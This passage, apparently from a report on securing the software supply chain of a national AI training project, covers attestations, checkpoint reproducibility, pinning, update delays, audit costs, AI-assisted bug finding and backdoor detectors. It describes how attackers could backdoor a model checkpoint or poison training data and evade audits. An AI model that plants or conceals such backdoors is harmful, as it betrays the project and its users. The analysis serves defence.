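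Attestations are more useful when an attacker bypasses the normal release process. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision, twice in quick succession. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the first malicious versions came through the project's real workflow, with attestations. For the second set, the attackers used an old publishing token that nobody had cancelled, and the missing attestations exposed the attack. LiteLLM's first compromise also involved a stolen token. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that if LiteLLM had already been using attestations, users could have noticed something odd about those versions, because Python's new lock file format records attestations.

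None of this would stop a malicious maintainer. Someone like Jia Tan could write a backdoor, approve it and release it with a perfect Level 3 record. But they would have to build from the public repository, where another programmer might read the instructions that activate the backdoor. SLSA has a separate set of rules for source code, including records of whether a change was reviewed, but a reviewer can still miss a well-disguised backdoor.

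Checking all these records for thousands of packages takes a lot of work, and SLSA says that few organisations can do it alone. The standard therefore lets a trusted verifier check everything once and publish a signed summary. A state could give this job to its cybersecurity agency, but the agency's systems would then become a very valuable target for attackers.

### Why nobody can check a model by training it again

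An auditor cannot check a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters, by retraining the model and comparing hashes, because rounding errors make every training run come out differently. The order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

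Suppose an attacker on the training cluster plants a backdoor in a checkpoint, and the cluster signs it as usual. An auditor repeats the training on clean machines and gets different parameters. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, this doesn't show whether the checkpoint was tampered with, because an honest run would also have given different parameters. SLSA and in-toto provide a signed record of how the checkpoint was produced, but the auditor then has to trust whoever signed it.

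Engineers can remove some of the variation. PyTorch has a setting that makes many operations deterministic, though usually slower. But repeating a run exactly requires essentially the same hardware and software, and if that software contains the backdoor, the second run will reproduce it. Repeating the production run of Apertus would also have taken another 6 million GPU-hours.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose three partial remedies. The one they consider most practical is to split the work into stages and repeat only those that give the same result every time, such as preparing the data or converting the finished model to a lower numerical precision. An auditor can then check these stages by comparing hashes of their outputs. This narrows the problem, but it doesn't cover the training run, which lasts for months and is probably where a saboteur would most want to interfere.

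An auditor could also test whether a repeated run is statistically similar to the first, if the project knows how much untampered runs normally differ. No project can afford many frontier runs to measure this, so it would have to extrapolate from smaller models. The test might catch sabotage that makes a model noticeably worse, but it would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase. The paper cites research on one kind of model in which corrupting 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor.

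Cesarano and Monperrus's third proposal relies on hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded. The record could show that the cluster ran the approved version of PyTorch, but not that this version was clean. They say that neither the statistical method nor the hardware method yet exists at the scale of frontier training. Whatever method it chooses, a project must keep detailed records from the first day, because nobody can recreate them later by rerunning the training.

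An AI bill of materials could record part of this history. In May 2026, CISA and its partners in the G7 published minimum elements for one, covering models, datasets, software, providers and licences. These elements are not mandatory, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). Cesarano and Monperrus object that such documents describe single items without connecting them. When researchers found images of child sexual abuse in the LAION-5B dataset in 2023, no software could list all the models trained on it. A national AI project would have the same difficulty tracing the effects of a poisoned dataset if it discovered the problem after using one model to train several others.

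### What governments require

American policy has moved away from compulsory paperwork. President Biden's executive order of May 2021, which followed the SolarWinds attack, led to a September 2022 rule requiring companies that sell software to federal agencies to attest to secure development practices. Companies did this by signing a form about their own practices, and no build system was involved. In January 2025, Biden ordered officials to write the requirement into federal procurement rules. The Trump administration retracted that directive, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts, and withdrew the 2022 rule on 23 January 2026.

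In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, budget director Vought (2026) called the old system "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still ask suppliers for the form or an SBOM, but they no longer have to. They must keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware. Lipner, who runs the software security industry body SAFECode, disagrees about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. His main complaint was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. Either way, the form was probably weak protection against a rival state, because an honest company can sign it without knowing that an attacker is in its build system.

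CISA's minimum elements, published six months after the withdrawal, create no new requirements. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, though it need only cover top-level dependencies. An SBOM for PyTorch could therefore name Jinja2 but omit MarkupSafe, which Jinja2 depends on. As adopted, most of the Act applies from December 2027.

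None of these rules appears to bind a classified AI project. The Act exempts products that companies develop exclusively for national security or defence, and those designed specifically to process classified information. In the United States, federal law largely excludes national security systems, including classified ones, from the budget office's authority over information security. An unclassified programme such as the Genesis Mission must meet the inventory requirement. The agencies in charge of classified systems can set stricter rules and may have done so without publishing them.

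A state can also impose requirements by contract. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies that want work on Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, to prepare detailed bills of materials for their whole supply chain. A national AI project could demand the same of NVIDIA and its server makers. But it has no contract with the volunteers who maintain MarkupSafe, so its own staff would have to prepare the bill of materials for that software.

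## Do private mirrors, pinned versions and sealed builds keep bad code out?

A bill of materials lists the code a project already has. To control what new code comes in, the project has to stop its machines from fetching software from the internet and give them another source, usually a private mirror. This is an organisation's own copy of a package registry, containing only the software it has admitted. Tidelift, a company that works with open-source maintainers, reports that after the SolarWinds attack, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies advised developers to keep a central repository of approved third-party software.

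The mirror has to replace the public registry, because an installer with two sources can pick the wrong one. In December 2022, users of PyTorch's nightly builds had pip set to search both PyTorch's own site and PyPI. *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* explains that pip takes the highest version number it finds across both, and the attacker had given the fake torchtriton package on PyPI a higher number than the real one. An installer restricted to a mirror would not have found the fake.

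How well a private mirror keeps out bad code depends largely on its rule for admitting packages. Some mirrors copy any package from the public registry the first time somebody requests it. Such a mirror would have supplied the poisoned LiteLLM within minutes of its release, and could have kept serving its saved copy after PyPI blocked the original. A stricter mirror admits a new version only after a test, a review or a delay.

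### Pins, copied source and sealed builds

A pin should fix a dependency's hash as well as its version. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so its output is not a proper lock file.

The hash matters because a version number can cover several files. A package's developers may publish one wheel for each type of machine, and the installer picks the one that fits best. As *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* points out, developers could also add files to a release long after its first upload. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could therefore have added a malicious wheel to a years-old version, and a user who had pinned that version without a hash might have installed it. With a hash in the lock file, the installer would have rejected the new file.

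PyPI partly closed this gap in July 2026 by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. It knew of no attack that had exploited the gap. The proposal had stalled because some developers added files to old releases to support new versions of Python, but the LiteLLM attack revived it. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI tells users not to rely on the restriction yet, since they have no standard way to check whether a release is closed. A project still needs hashes, because an attacker can add a file to a release that is only ten days old.

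Vendoring goes further by copying a dependency's source code into the project's own code base and building it there, so the project no longer relies on the registry, the publishing account or the upstream build machine. It would have kept out the malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, which never appeared in the public source code. It might also have kept the xz backdoor from activating, because the instructions that activated it were missing from the public repository. However, the project's own staff have to notice and import every upstream fix.

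A hermetic build has no network access and can use only inputs its developers have declared. Bazel, which came from Google, and Nix are two common tools for this. Bazel can run each build step in a sandbox that contains only the files the step declares. Nix normally labels a package with a hash of all its inputs, including the compiler, so changing any input changes the label. Nix allows downloads only where a developer has written down the expected hash.

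These rules stop a build script from fetching extra code or picking up a stray library from the build machine. They don't keep out malicious code in a declared input, including the compiler. A hermetic build of the xz release package would have contained the backdoor, because everything the backdoor needed was in that package.

The last barrier is to cut the cluster's outbound connections, including DNS, which the fake torchtriton used to send out stolen files. Without those connections, the LiteLLM malware could have collected passwords but not sent them out. Its runaway copies would still have used up the machines' memory.

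### Why AI software is hard to seal

AI software comes largely as compiled files, some of them very large. The genuine torchtriton was hosted on PyTorch's own site because it was too big for PyPI. A matching hash shows that a wheel has not changed, but that is of limited use if nobody has examined the compiled code inside. A project can build PyTorch from source, but the build still includes NVIDIA's closed-source libraries as precompiled binaries.

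Packages also depend on particular versions of one another. PyTorch's standard Linux wheels for NVIDIA GPUs require exact versions of NVIDIA's mathematics and communication libraries, and those libraries need a recent enough driver. A security fix in one of them may therefore require a new build of PyTorch, a new driver on every machine and new performance tests. In practice a project would admit the whole set of versions together, so reviewers would have far more to check than the few lines that fixed the flaw.

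PyTorch's run-time compiler, torch.compile, generates new GPU kernels when the job starts, after any hermetic build has finished, so no lock file can contain their hashes. A project could generate the kernels beforehand on a build machine with the same type of GPU, sign them and turn off compilation on the cluster. Researchers would then have to go back to the build machine whenever a change to the model needed a new kernel.

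Nightly builds conflict with almost every admission rule because there is a new one each day. Researchers use them to get features early. In a PyTorch forum discussion of the torchtriton attack, one user said TorchDynamo, which became part of torch.compile, was an important reason to try the nightly version at the time. If a project holds each nightly build for two weeks, its researchers get two-week-old experimental code, including bugs that PyTorch's developers have since fixed. It would make more sense to allow nightly builds only on a separate network that has no access to the model's parameters.

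### A 14-day wait, applied to known attacks

The easiest admission rule is to wait. Under this rule, which developers call a cooldown, the installer or mirror ignores any version younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody finds any malware first. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for the practice in November 2025. Eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Toolmakers adopted the idea quickly. The two best-known Python installers, pip and uv, can now apply a rolling delay, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, waits three days by default.

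Far fewer projects had chosen a delay for themselves. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular code repositories had turned on Dependabot's optional delay in its first ten months, usually setting it to seven days.

The table applies a stricter rule of 14 days to torchtriton, both LiteLLM attacks and xz.

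| Malicious release | Published | Removed or discovered | First day the rule would admit it | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | 8 January 2023 | Yes |
| LiteLLM, first attack | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes later | 7 April 2026 | Yes |
| LiteLLM, second attack | 21 October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes later | 4 November 2026 | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0 | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 9 March 2024 | No |

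A rule of waiting 14 days before adopting a new version would have let in the xz backdoor 20 days before Freund reported it. Stable Linux distributions avoided the backdoor because their maintainers adopt new versions much more slowly than that.

A seven-day wait would have given the same four results as a two-week wait. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM code but let in torchtriton on 28 December, two days before PyTorch learned of the malicious package.

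A delay on installing new releases works only if it covers every source, including container images. The poisoned LiteLLM images stayed up for almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package. The delay also has to be counted from the release date. For components of automated builds on GitHub, Dependabot has instead used the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day check.

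Waiting before installing a new release gives security companies time to scan it, which they do without needing a victim to report a problem. Their researchers caught the second LiteLLM attack and both malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit. Critics object that waiting works only if somebody else installs the release first, and they are partly right. The first LiteLLM attack was exposed when a laptop froze, and if everyone had waited a fortnight, that would have happened two weeks later.

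A patient attacker is a harder problem. Security specialist John Strand told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that waiting assumes "malicious activity is obvious and immediate", which the xz attack was not. An attacker who knows a project's waiting period can write code that stays inactive until it ends, or that acts only on the project's cluster. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a package's age is weak evidence that it is safe. Sonatype sells competing protection, but the objection seems right. Woodruff's count also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

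### The cost of late fixes

The same rule delays security fixes. Suppose that a training stack receives 100 a year and that each one waits 14 days. The average number of publicly known flaws that remain open because of the rule is

100 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.8.

With a seven-day wait it would be 1.9. The real number of fixes depends on the software stack, but this figure rises in proportion to both the number of fixes and the delay.

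The risk of waiting to install updates depends on how soon attackers use a flaw after its disclosure. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, estimated that attackers took an average of five days after a patch's release to exploit the flaws they used in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. At that speed, a project that waited 14 days to install a patch would be exposed for nine days. The interval is probably shorter in 2026, because AI models can now help attackers work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority of all flaws.

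Two weeks is not long by ordinary standards. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how quickly projects that use Java packages adopt security releases. Where there was evidence of Dependabot's security alerts, the median delay was 73.2 days, and 46.9% of the adoptions came more than 90 days late. Projects that had set up routine version updates had a median delay of 10.4 days, but there were far fewer of them, and they may simply have been better maintained.

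For a national AI project, it is more important to compare the delay with how long a rival may have secretly known about a flaw. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an earlier RAND finding about zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. The median time between an exploit developer finding one and an outsider finding the same flaw was five years. If a rival has already known about a flaw for years, another 14 days adds little risk. The delay matters more for flaws that the rival learns about from the public fix.

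Isolation reduces the danger too, because an outsider cannot directly reach a flaw in a library on a sealed cluster. The rival would need an insider or a way to put the attack into a file that the project imports, such as training data. A two-week delay is much less risky on the training cluster than on the servers and laptops that connect to the internet.

The usual compromise is to exempt security fixes from the delay. Dependabot and a similar tool called Renovate do this by default. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay when the version already in use has a published security warning. But a malicious maintainer in Jia Tan's position could use the exemption to avoid the delay, by disclosing a real bug and hiding a backdoor in the release that fixes it.

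A careful project would copy only the lines that fix the flaw into the version it already runs. Its staff could review a short change in hours, while a full release might take weeks. This requires engineers who understand each package well enough to separate the fix from the release's other changes, and it doesn't work for NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

### What the highest security levels require

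RAND's report defines five security levels for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

- Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal groups and insiders. It requires a software inventory and very frequent updates.
- SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. It requires strict lists of permitted applications and SLSA Level 3 build records for all software.
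- SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It requires a completely isolated network for stored parameters and "strong limitations on software providers", for example using only software that the organisation or "an extremely reliable source" has developed.

Probably no current training stack built on public packages meets these conditions as written. PyPI's attestations fall short of SLSA Level 3, so a project would have to rebuild most of its packages on its own platform to meet SL4. SL5 is even harder to meet, because a literal reading would exclude MarkupSafe and probably PyTorch. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker,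 while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level, SL5, practical for a laboratory to build. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

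The draft divides the project's machines into two zones, both on an air-gapped network with no connection to outside networks. Training takes place in "Weight Enclaves", the only systems with direct access to the protected models. No code may run in an enclave until the organisation has tested and signed it, and staff cannot write and run code there interactively. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models may run code that has not had a full human review, but only in confined environments with few privileges.

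Within an enclave, the GPU itself must check the signature on all code it executes, including the individual operations in a training job. Ordinary use of torch.compile would break this rule. One alternative in the draft is to allow only kernels that the organisation has already checked, alone and in combination, for ways to leak data. The Task Force lists as an open question whether such mechanisms are feasible for training.

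The draft says little about third-party software; its supply-chain measures mainly concern hardware and training data. It tells organisations to develop their own versions of critical components when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and to keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them. But it doesn't specify which parts of a training stack are critical, or how to test PyTorch against an attacker with a billion-dollar budget. The Task Force calls the document preliminary and limited it to measures that take years to prepare, which would surely include replacing a framework. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an IFP proposal by Nevo, who led the RAND report, makes software security one part of a national programme to reach SL5.

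Frontier laboratories publish little about how they admit outside code. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) gives one of the fuller accounts. It extends to AI both SLSA and Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal check on which software may run in Google's data centres. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' parameters, which makes theft harder but does not affect what code gets in. Security chiefs or their deputies at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the Task Force notes that this does not mean they endorse all of it. None of this is a public claim that a laboratory trains its models under SL5 conditions.

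### What a sealed cluster does to a backdoor

Isolation lets the project decide when its code changes, so a thief who steals a maintainer's password can't immediately change what runs on the cluster.

Pinning a version doesn't remove a backdoor already in it, and the package's hash will match the lock file every time. A sealed cluster does cut off the attacker's contact with the backdoor. The SolarWinds attackers used reports from infected networks to choose their victims, then sent further instructions. A backdoor on a sealed cluster can't send reports or receive instructions, so its target and instructions must be written in advance. This is a serious obstacle to stealing a model but a smaller one to slowing or corrupting its training.

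## How long would it take to audit the code?

A pinned version never changes, so a national AI project has to audit it before pinning it. Reading the source code of a typical AI system once would take roughly a thousand person-years. AI systems could probably search the same code at a cost of a few million dollars, and they already find bugs faster than people can fix them. There is much less evidence that they can find a backdoor hidden by a skilled enemy.

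### How much code there is

The 48 open-source projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 packages as dependencies. Including those packages' own dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and adds 309 million lines. The whole stack therefore has about 392 million lines, with nearly four lines from dependencies for every line in the projects themselves.

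To build the list, the two researchers wrote down the jobs software does in an AI system, such as organising a training run or storing finished models. They then asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, showed that somebody used it in production. The list describes a plausible stack rather than the inventory of an actual laboratory.

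For a training project, the total is too high in one way, though too low in several others. It is too high because it includes software for collecting data and for serving a finished model to users, much of which does not belong on a training cluster. Of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, 51 million are in a shared layer of containers, monitoring and build systems, and a training project needs only part of that layer.

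The line count is too low partly because, like the package count, it omits GPU drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code. The researchers' map of dependencies also leaves out a container's use of the Linux kernel. They excluded vendored files, so the count misses the copies of other projects inside PyTorch. NVIDIA's closed libraries have no public source lines to count, so a state would have to check them in some other way.

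### One reading by people

Suppose that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. One reading of the whole stack then takes

392,000,000 ÷ 200 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 1,090 reviewer-years.

The 48 chosen projects alone would take about 230.

The reading speed is an assumption. Guides to code review commonly suggest a few hundred lines an hour, but that rate is for programmers who know the code and are looking for accidental mistakes. Someone looking for a disguised backdoor in unfamiliar numerical code would surely be slower. At 100 lines an hour the estimate doubles, and it doubles again if two people must read every line.

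Finding enough qualified reviewers would be harder than paying them. If each reviewer cost $300,000 a year, reading all the code would cost about $330 million, which a state could afford for a project it compared to the Manhattan Project. But finishing within six months, roughly the lead that American model-makers recently had over Chinese ones, would take about 2,180 reviewers. They would have to understand compilers, networking or GPU programming, and most would need security clearances. Hiring them would probably take many of them away from building the model.

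The code also changes during the audit. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of this stack changes in a year, but if a fifth of the lines did, reading the changes alone would occupy about 220 people permanently. A team of 500 could read a frozen copy of the stack in 2.2 years, but would need almost four if it also had to keep up with the changes.

Human reading also misses some vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages that 52 open-source language models depend on. Half had stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Most of this code was public the whole time, but people may not have read it, so a paid audit should do better.

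### Reading less of it

Removing a package takes less work than auditing it. Liu and colleagues found that the 52 models' repositories used 482 different packages, including Python's standard library, and that 60.1% of these appeared in only one repository and 11% in more than ten. This suggests that developers often pick different packages for similar work, and a national AI project could drop many of them by choosing one package for each job and forbidding the rest.

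The number of lines of code removed is harder to estimate. A training project would have to keep PyTorch, a very large package that nearly everyone uses. Engineers can also remove the parts of a package that they don't use, such as PyTorch's support for processors the project doesn't own. This is risky in Python because a program can load code by name while it runs, so a tool can't always identify which functions are unnecessary. The project would also have to maintain its own stripped version.

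If a project could cut the stack to a tenth of its size, reading it once would take about 110 reviewer-years, or 220 people working for six months. A large state could manage that. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and a project would need to test such a reduction on a real training job before planning on it.

### One reading by AI

At about ten tokens a line (a token is the unit of text that a language model processes), the whole stack comes to roughly 4 billion input tokens. Reading everything once would cost about $20,000 at $5 per million input tokens, or about $100,000 at $25 per million, and either amount is minor for a national project.

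But a single pass is a poor audit, because an AI system finds a bug and proves that it is real by opening the same files many times, writing test inputs and running the program. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a competition that gives a better idea of the cost.

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects for about 143 hours with no human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code, most modelled on old bugs. *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, for instance by crashing the program, and more for a patch that fixed it.

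The teams spent far less than their limit. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by second-placed Trail of Bits, gives a total of $359,000 for 54 million lines, including $82,000 for language models. At that rate, searching 392 million lines would cost about $2.6 million.

This estimate is probably too low, because the 54 million lines seem to include some code several times. Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines, appeared in seven challenges. The 24 projects with scored challenges contain only about 9.6 million lines in total. On that basis, the search would cost closer to $15 million, which is still very little for a state.

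| Code to audit | Lines | One reading by people | One reading by AI | AI search at the competition's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the count | 392 million | 1,090 reviewer-years | 3.9 billion tokens | $2.6 million to $15 million |
| The 48 chosen projects | 82.6 million | 230 reviewer-years | 0.8 billion tokens | $0.5 million to $3 million |
| A tenth of everything | 39 million | 110 reviewer-years | 0.4 billion tokens | $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

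The teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. They also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

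An audit of a training stack would be harder than the competition. All the challenges were in C or Java, while AI software is largely Python, C++ and GPU code. Every scored project came with a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code, and the organisers excluded five challenges that had none. Zhang and colleagues also found that fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on altered inputs until it fails, could find 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model.

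Ordinary engineering problems often stopped the systems. Wireshark's compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which may have knocked out two of the leading teams. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on competition infrastructure that no longer existed. After adapting the winning system to run elsewhere, they used it to find ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

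On the other hand, the competition used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at this work.

### Finding bugs is no longer the slow part

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release because of its skill at hacking. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets them look for flaws in important software before attackers have similar models. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these results for the scan as of 22 May:

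| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| It was real | 1,587 |
| It was real, and people agreed it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a high or critical flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

By 22 May, people had checked fewer than a third of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. Somebody had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. False alarms were not the main problem, since about 91% of the checked findings were real.

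Repair was even slower. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly. Anthropic pointed out in May that many reports were recent and that it might have missed patches released without a public notice.

Six months later, those explanations look less convincing. The security company VulnCheck tracks Anthropic's published list of findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, its researcher Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes and 26,153 findings in early September. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reported 217 fixes and 37,966 findings as of 9 November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and recorded 15 more fixes.

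These numbers probably make repair look worse than it is. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and counts only the fixes that Anthropic has recorded. As of September, Anthropic had reported only about 2,100 of its findings to maintainers, who were unlikely to fix flaws they hadn't been told about. Still, outsiders can't check the roughly 80% of findings that Anthropic has not made public. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said in June that the data looked odd and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

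The share of real bugs also depends on who judges them. VulnCheck says the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Those reports came from a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. A small sample from one project is weak evidence, but someone who knows how people use a program can consider a bug harmless even when the finder calls it a vulnerability.

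Many maintainers were short of time even before security reports increased. In a report on 23 critical open-source projects, 11 had only one or two maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs.

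A finished patch may also fail to reach users. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a software project's main code but not to any released version. An AI project that installs only official releases would still be running the flawed code, while anyone, including a rival, could read the fix in the public code.

### Repairing the project's own copy

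A national AI project can patch its own copy of each package instead of waiting for the maintainers, and organisations that repair their own code have been much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy.

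Anthropic expected its scan of about 1,000 projects to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If a national AI project found 4,000 in its stack, and each took an engineer five eight-hour days to confirm, repair and test, the work would take 160,000 hours, or about 89 engineer-years. Roughly 180 engineers could finish it in six months. The number of flaws and the five days are guesses, but the work seems feasible for a state and far smaller than reading all the code by hand.

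AI can write many of the patches, but someone competent has to check them. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the competition's flaws and inputs that triggered them. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. For the competition's two highest-scoring finalists, 16% and 21% of patches were faulty.

Some of the faulty patches only hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the calculation depended on neighbouring pixels. A similar mistake in a mathematics library could slightly corrupt every training run without causing a crash. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes,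 but passing all the tests is still weak evidence that numerical code is correct.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that the strongest results for AI monitoring and repair still come from controlled or pilot settings. It also reports that, by most assessments, China either has models with comparable hacking skills or will have them in slightly less than a year. A rival with such models could search the same public code and would need only one flaw that it can reach and use, while the project has to fix all of them. The project's list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for theft.

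### Looking for a deliberate backdoor

Bug-finding systems work well partly because a computer can confirm many bugs. If an input makes a program crash or read memory it shouldn't, the program has a bug. A backdoor usually doesn't cause a crash, because the program is doing what the backdoor's author intended. A reviewer has to work out that nobody else would have wanted the program to do that.

A good bug finder can still catch a backdoor disguised as an ordinary mistake, such as a missing length check. Patching the flaw removes the backdoor even if nobody realizes it was planted. If AI systems find most simple errors, a rival state has to write a subtler backdoor, which takes longer and may be less reliable.

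The AI Cyber Challenge included a few openly malicious features. Some contained the word "flag", a term from hacking contests, and the patching agents only had to delete them. Another backdoor was obfuscated, meaning its code was deliberately hard to understand, and no team patched it. This is a tiny sample, but a rival's intelligence service would not mark its backdoors with a recognizable word.

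*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) is the best recent test of a detector for backdoors in source code. The detector, Lily, compares a new version of a program with the previous one. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records which system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program) each input causes. It raises an alarm only if an input causes a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the same input did not cause in the old one. It then points to the changed lines responsible.

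Suppose a file server normally answers a login by reading a password file. If one strange user name makes the new version open a command line for the visitor, and the old version didn't do this, Lily should raise an alarm. An attacker put such a backdoor into the file server vsFTPd in 2011.

The researchers tried Lily on 13 open-source projects, using both real and invented backdoors. They ran it 20 times on each version:

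| What Lily checked | Harmless samples | Backdoored samples | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single code changes | 432 | 13 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

If a project admitted one new release of each of the 11,508 packages, a 4.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 495 false alarms. A small team could check them all, because Lily narrowed the suspicious code to fewer than a dozen lines, even for releases that changed millions of lines.

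But Lily would help less with a training stack than these figures suggest. It needs a fuzzing harness for each program, and many packages don't have one. It compares a new version of a program with an old one, so it can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a one-off audit with a different tool, ROSA, before a project starts using Lily. They think Lily would probably have stopped past attacks on vsFTPd, ProFTPD and PHP, but the xz attack is not among those they list.

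A more serious limit is that Lily measures system calls. The researchers assume that any meaningful backdoor must make them, because it has to affect something outside the program. This makes sense for a backdoor that lets a stranger log in or sends files away, but not for sabotage of the model itself. A library that rounds certain numbers badly can spoil a training run without making any unusual system calls, because the damage is in the program's normal output. The same applies to a GPU kernel that makes a small error only when thousands of processors work together, a condition that a ten-minute test on one machine would never create.

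Reviewers could instead compare a mathematical function's output with that of a slow, simple version they trust. This should catch errors that appear on ordinary inputs, but it will probably miss errors that appear only on rare inputs, unless the reviewers happen to test those inputs.

### Why a clean audit proves little

Suppose that the project's security staff think there is a 30% chance that a rival has planted a backdoor in the stack. They audit the code and find nothing. If the audit detects a share *d* of such backdoors, the remaining chance is

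0.3 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7].

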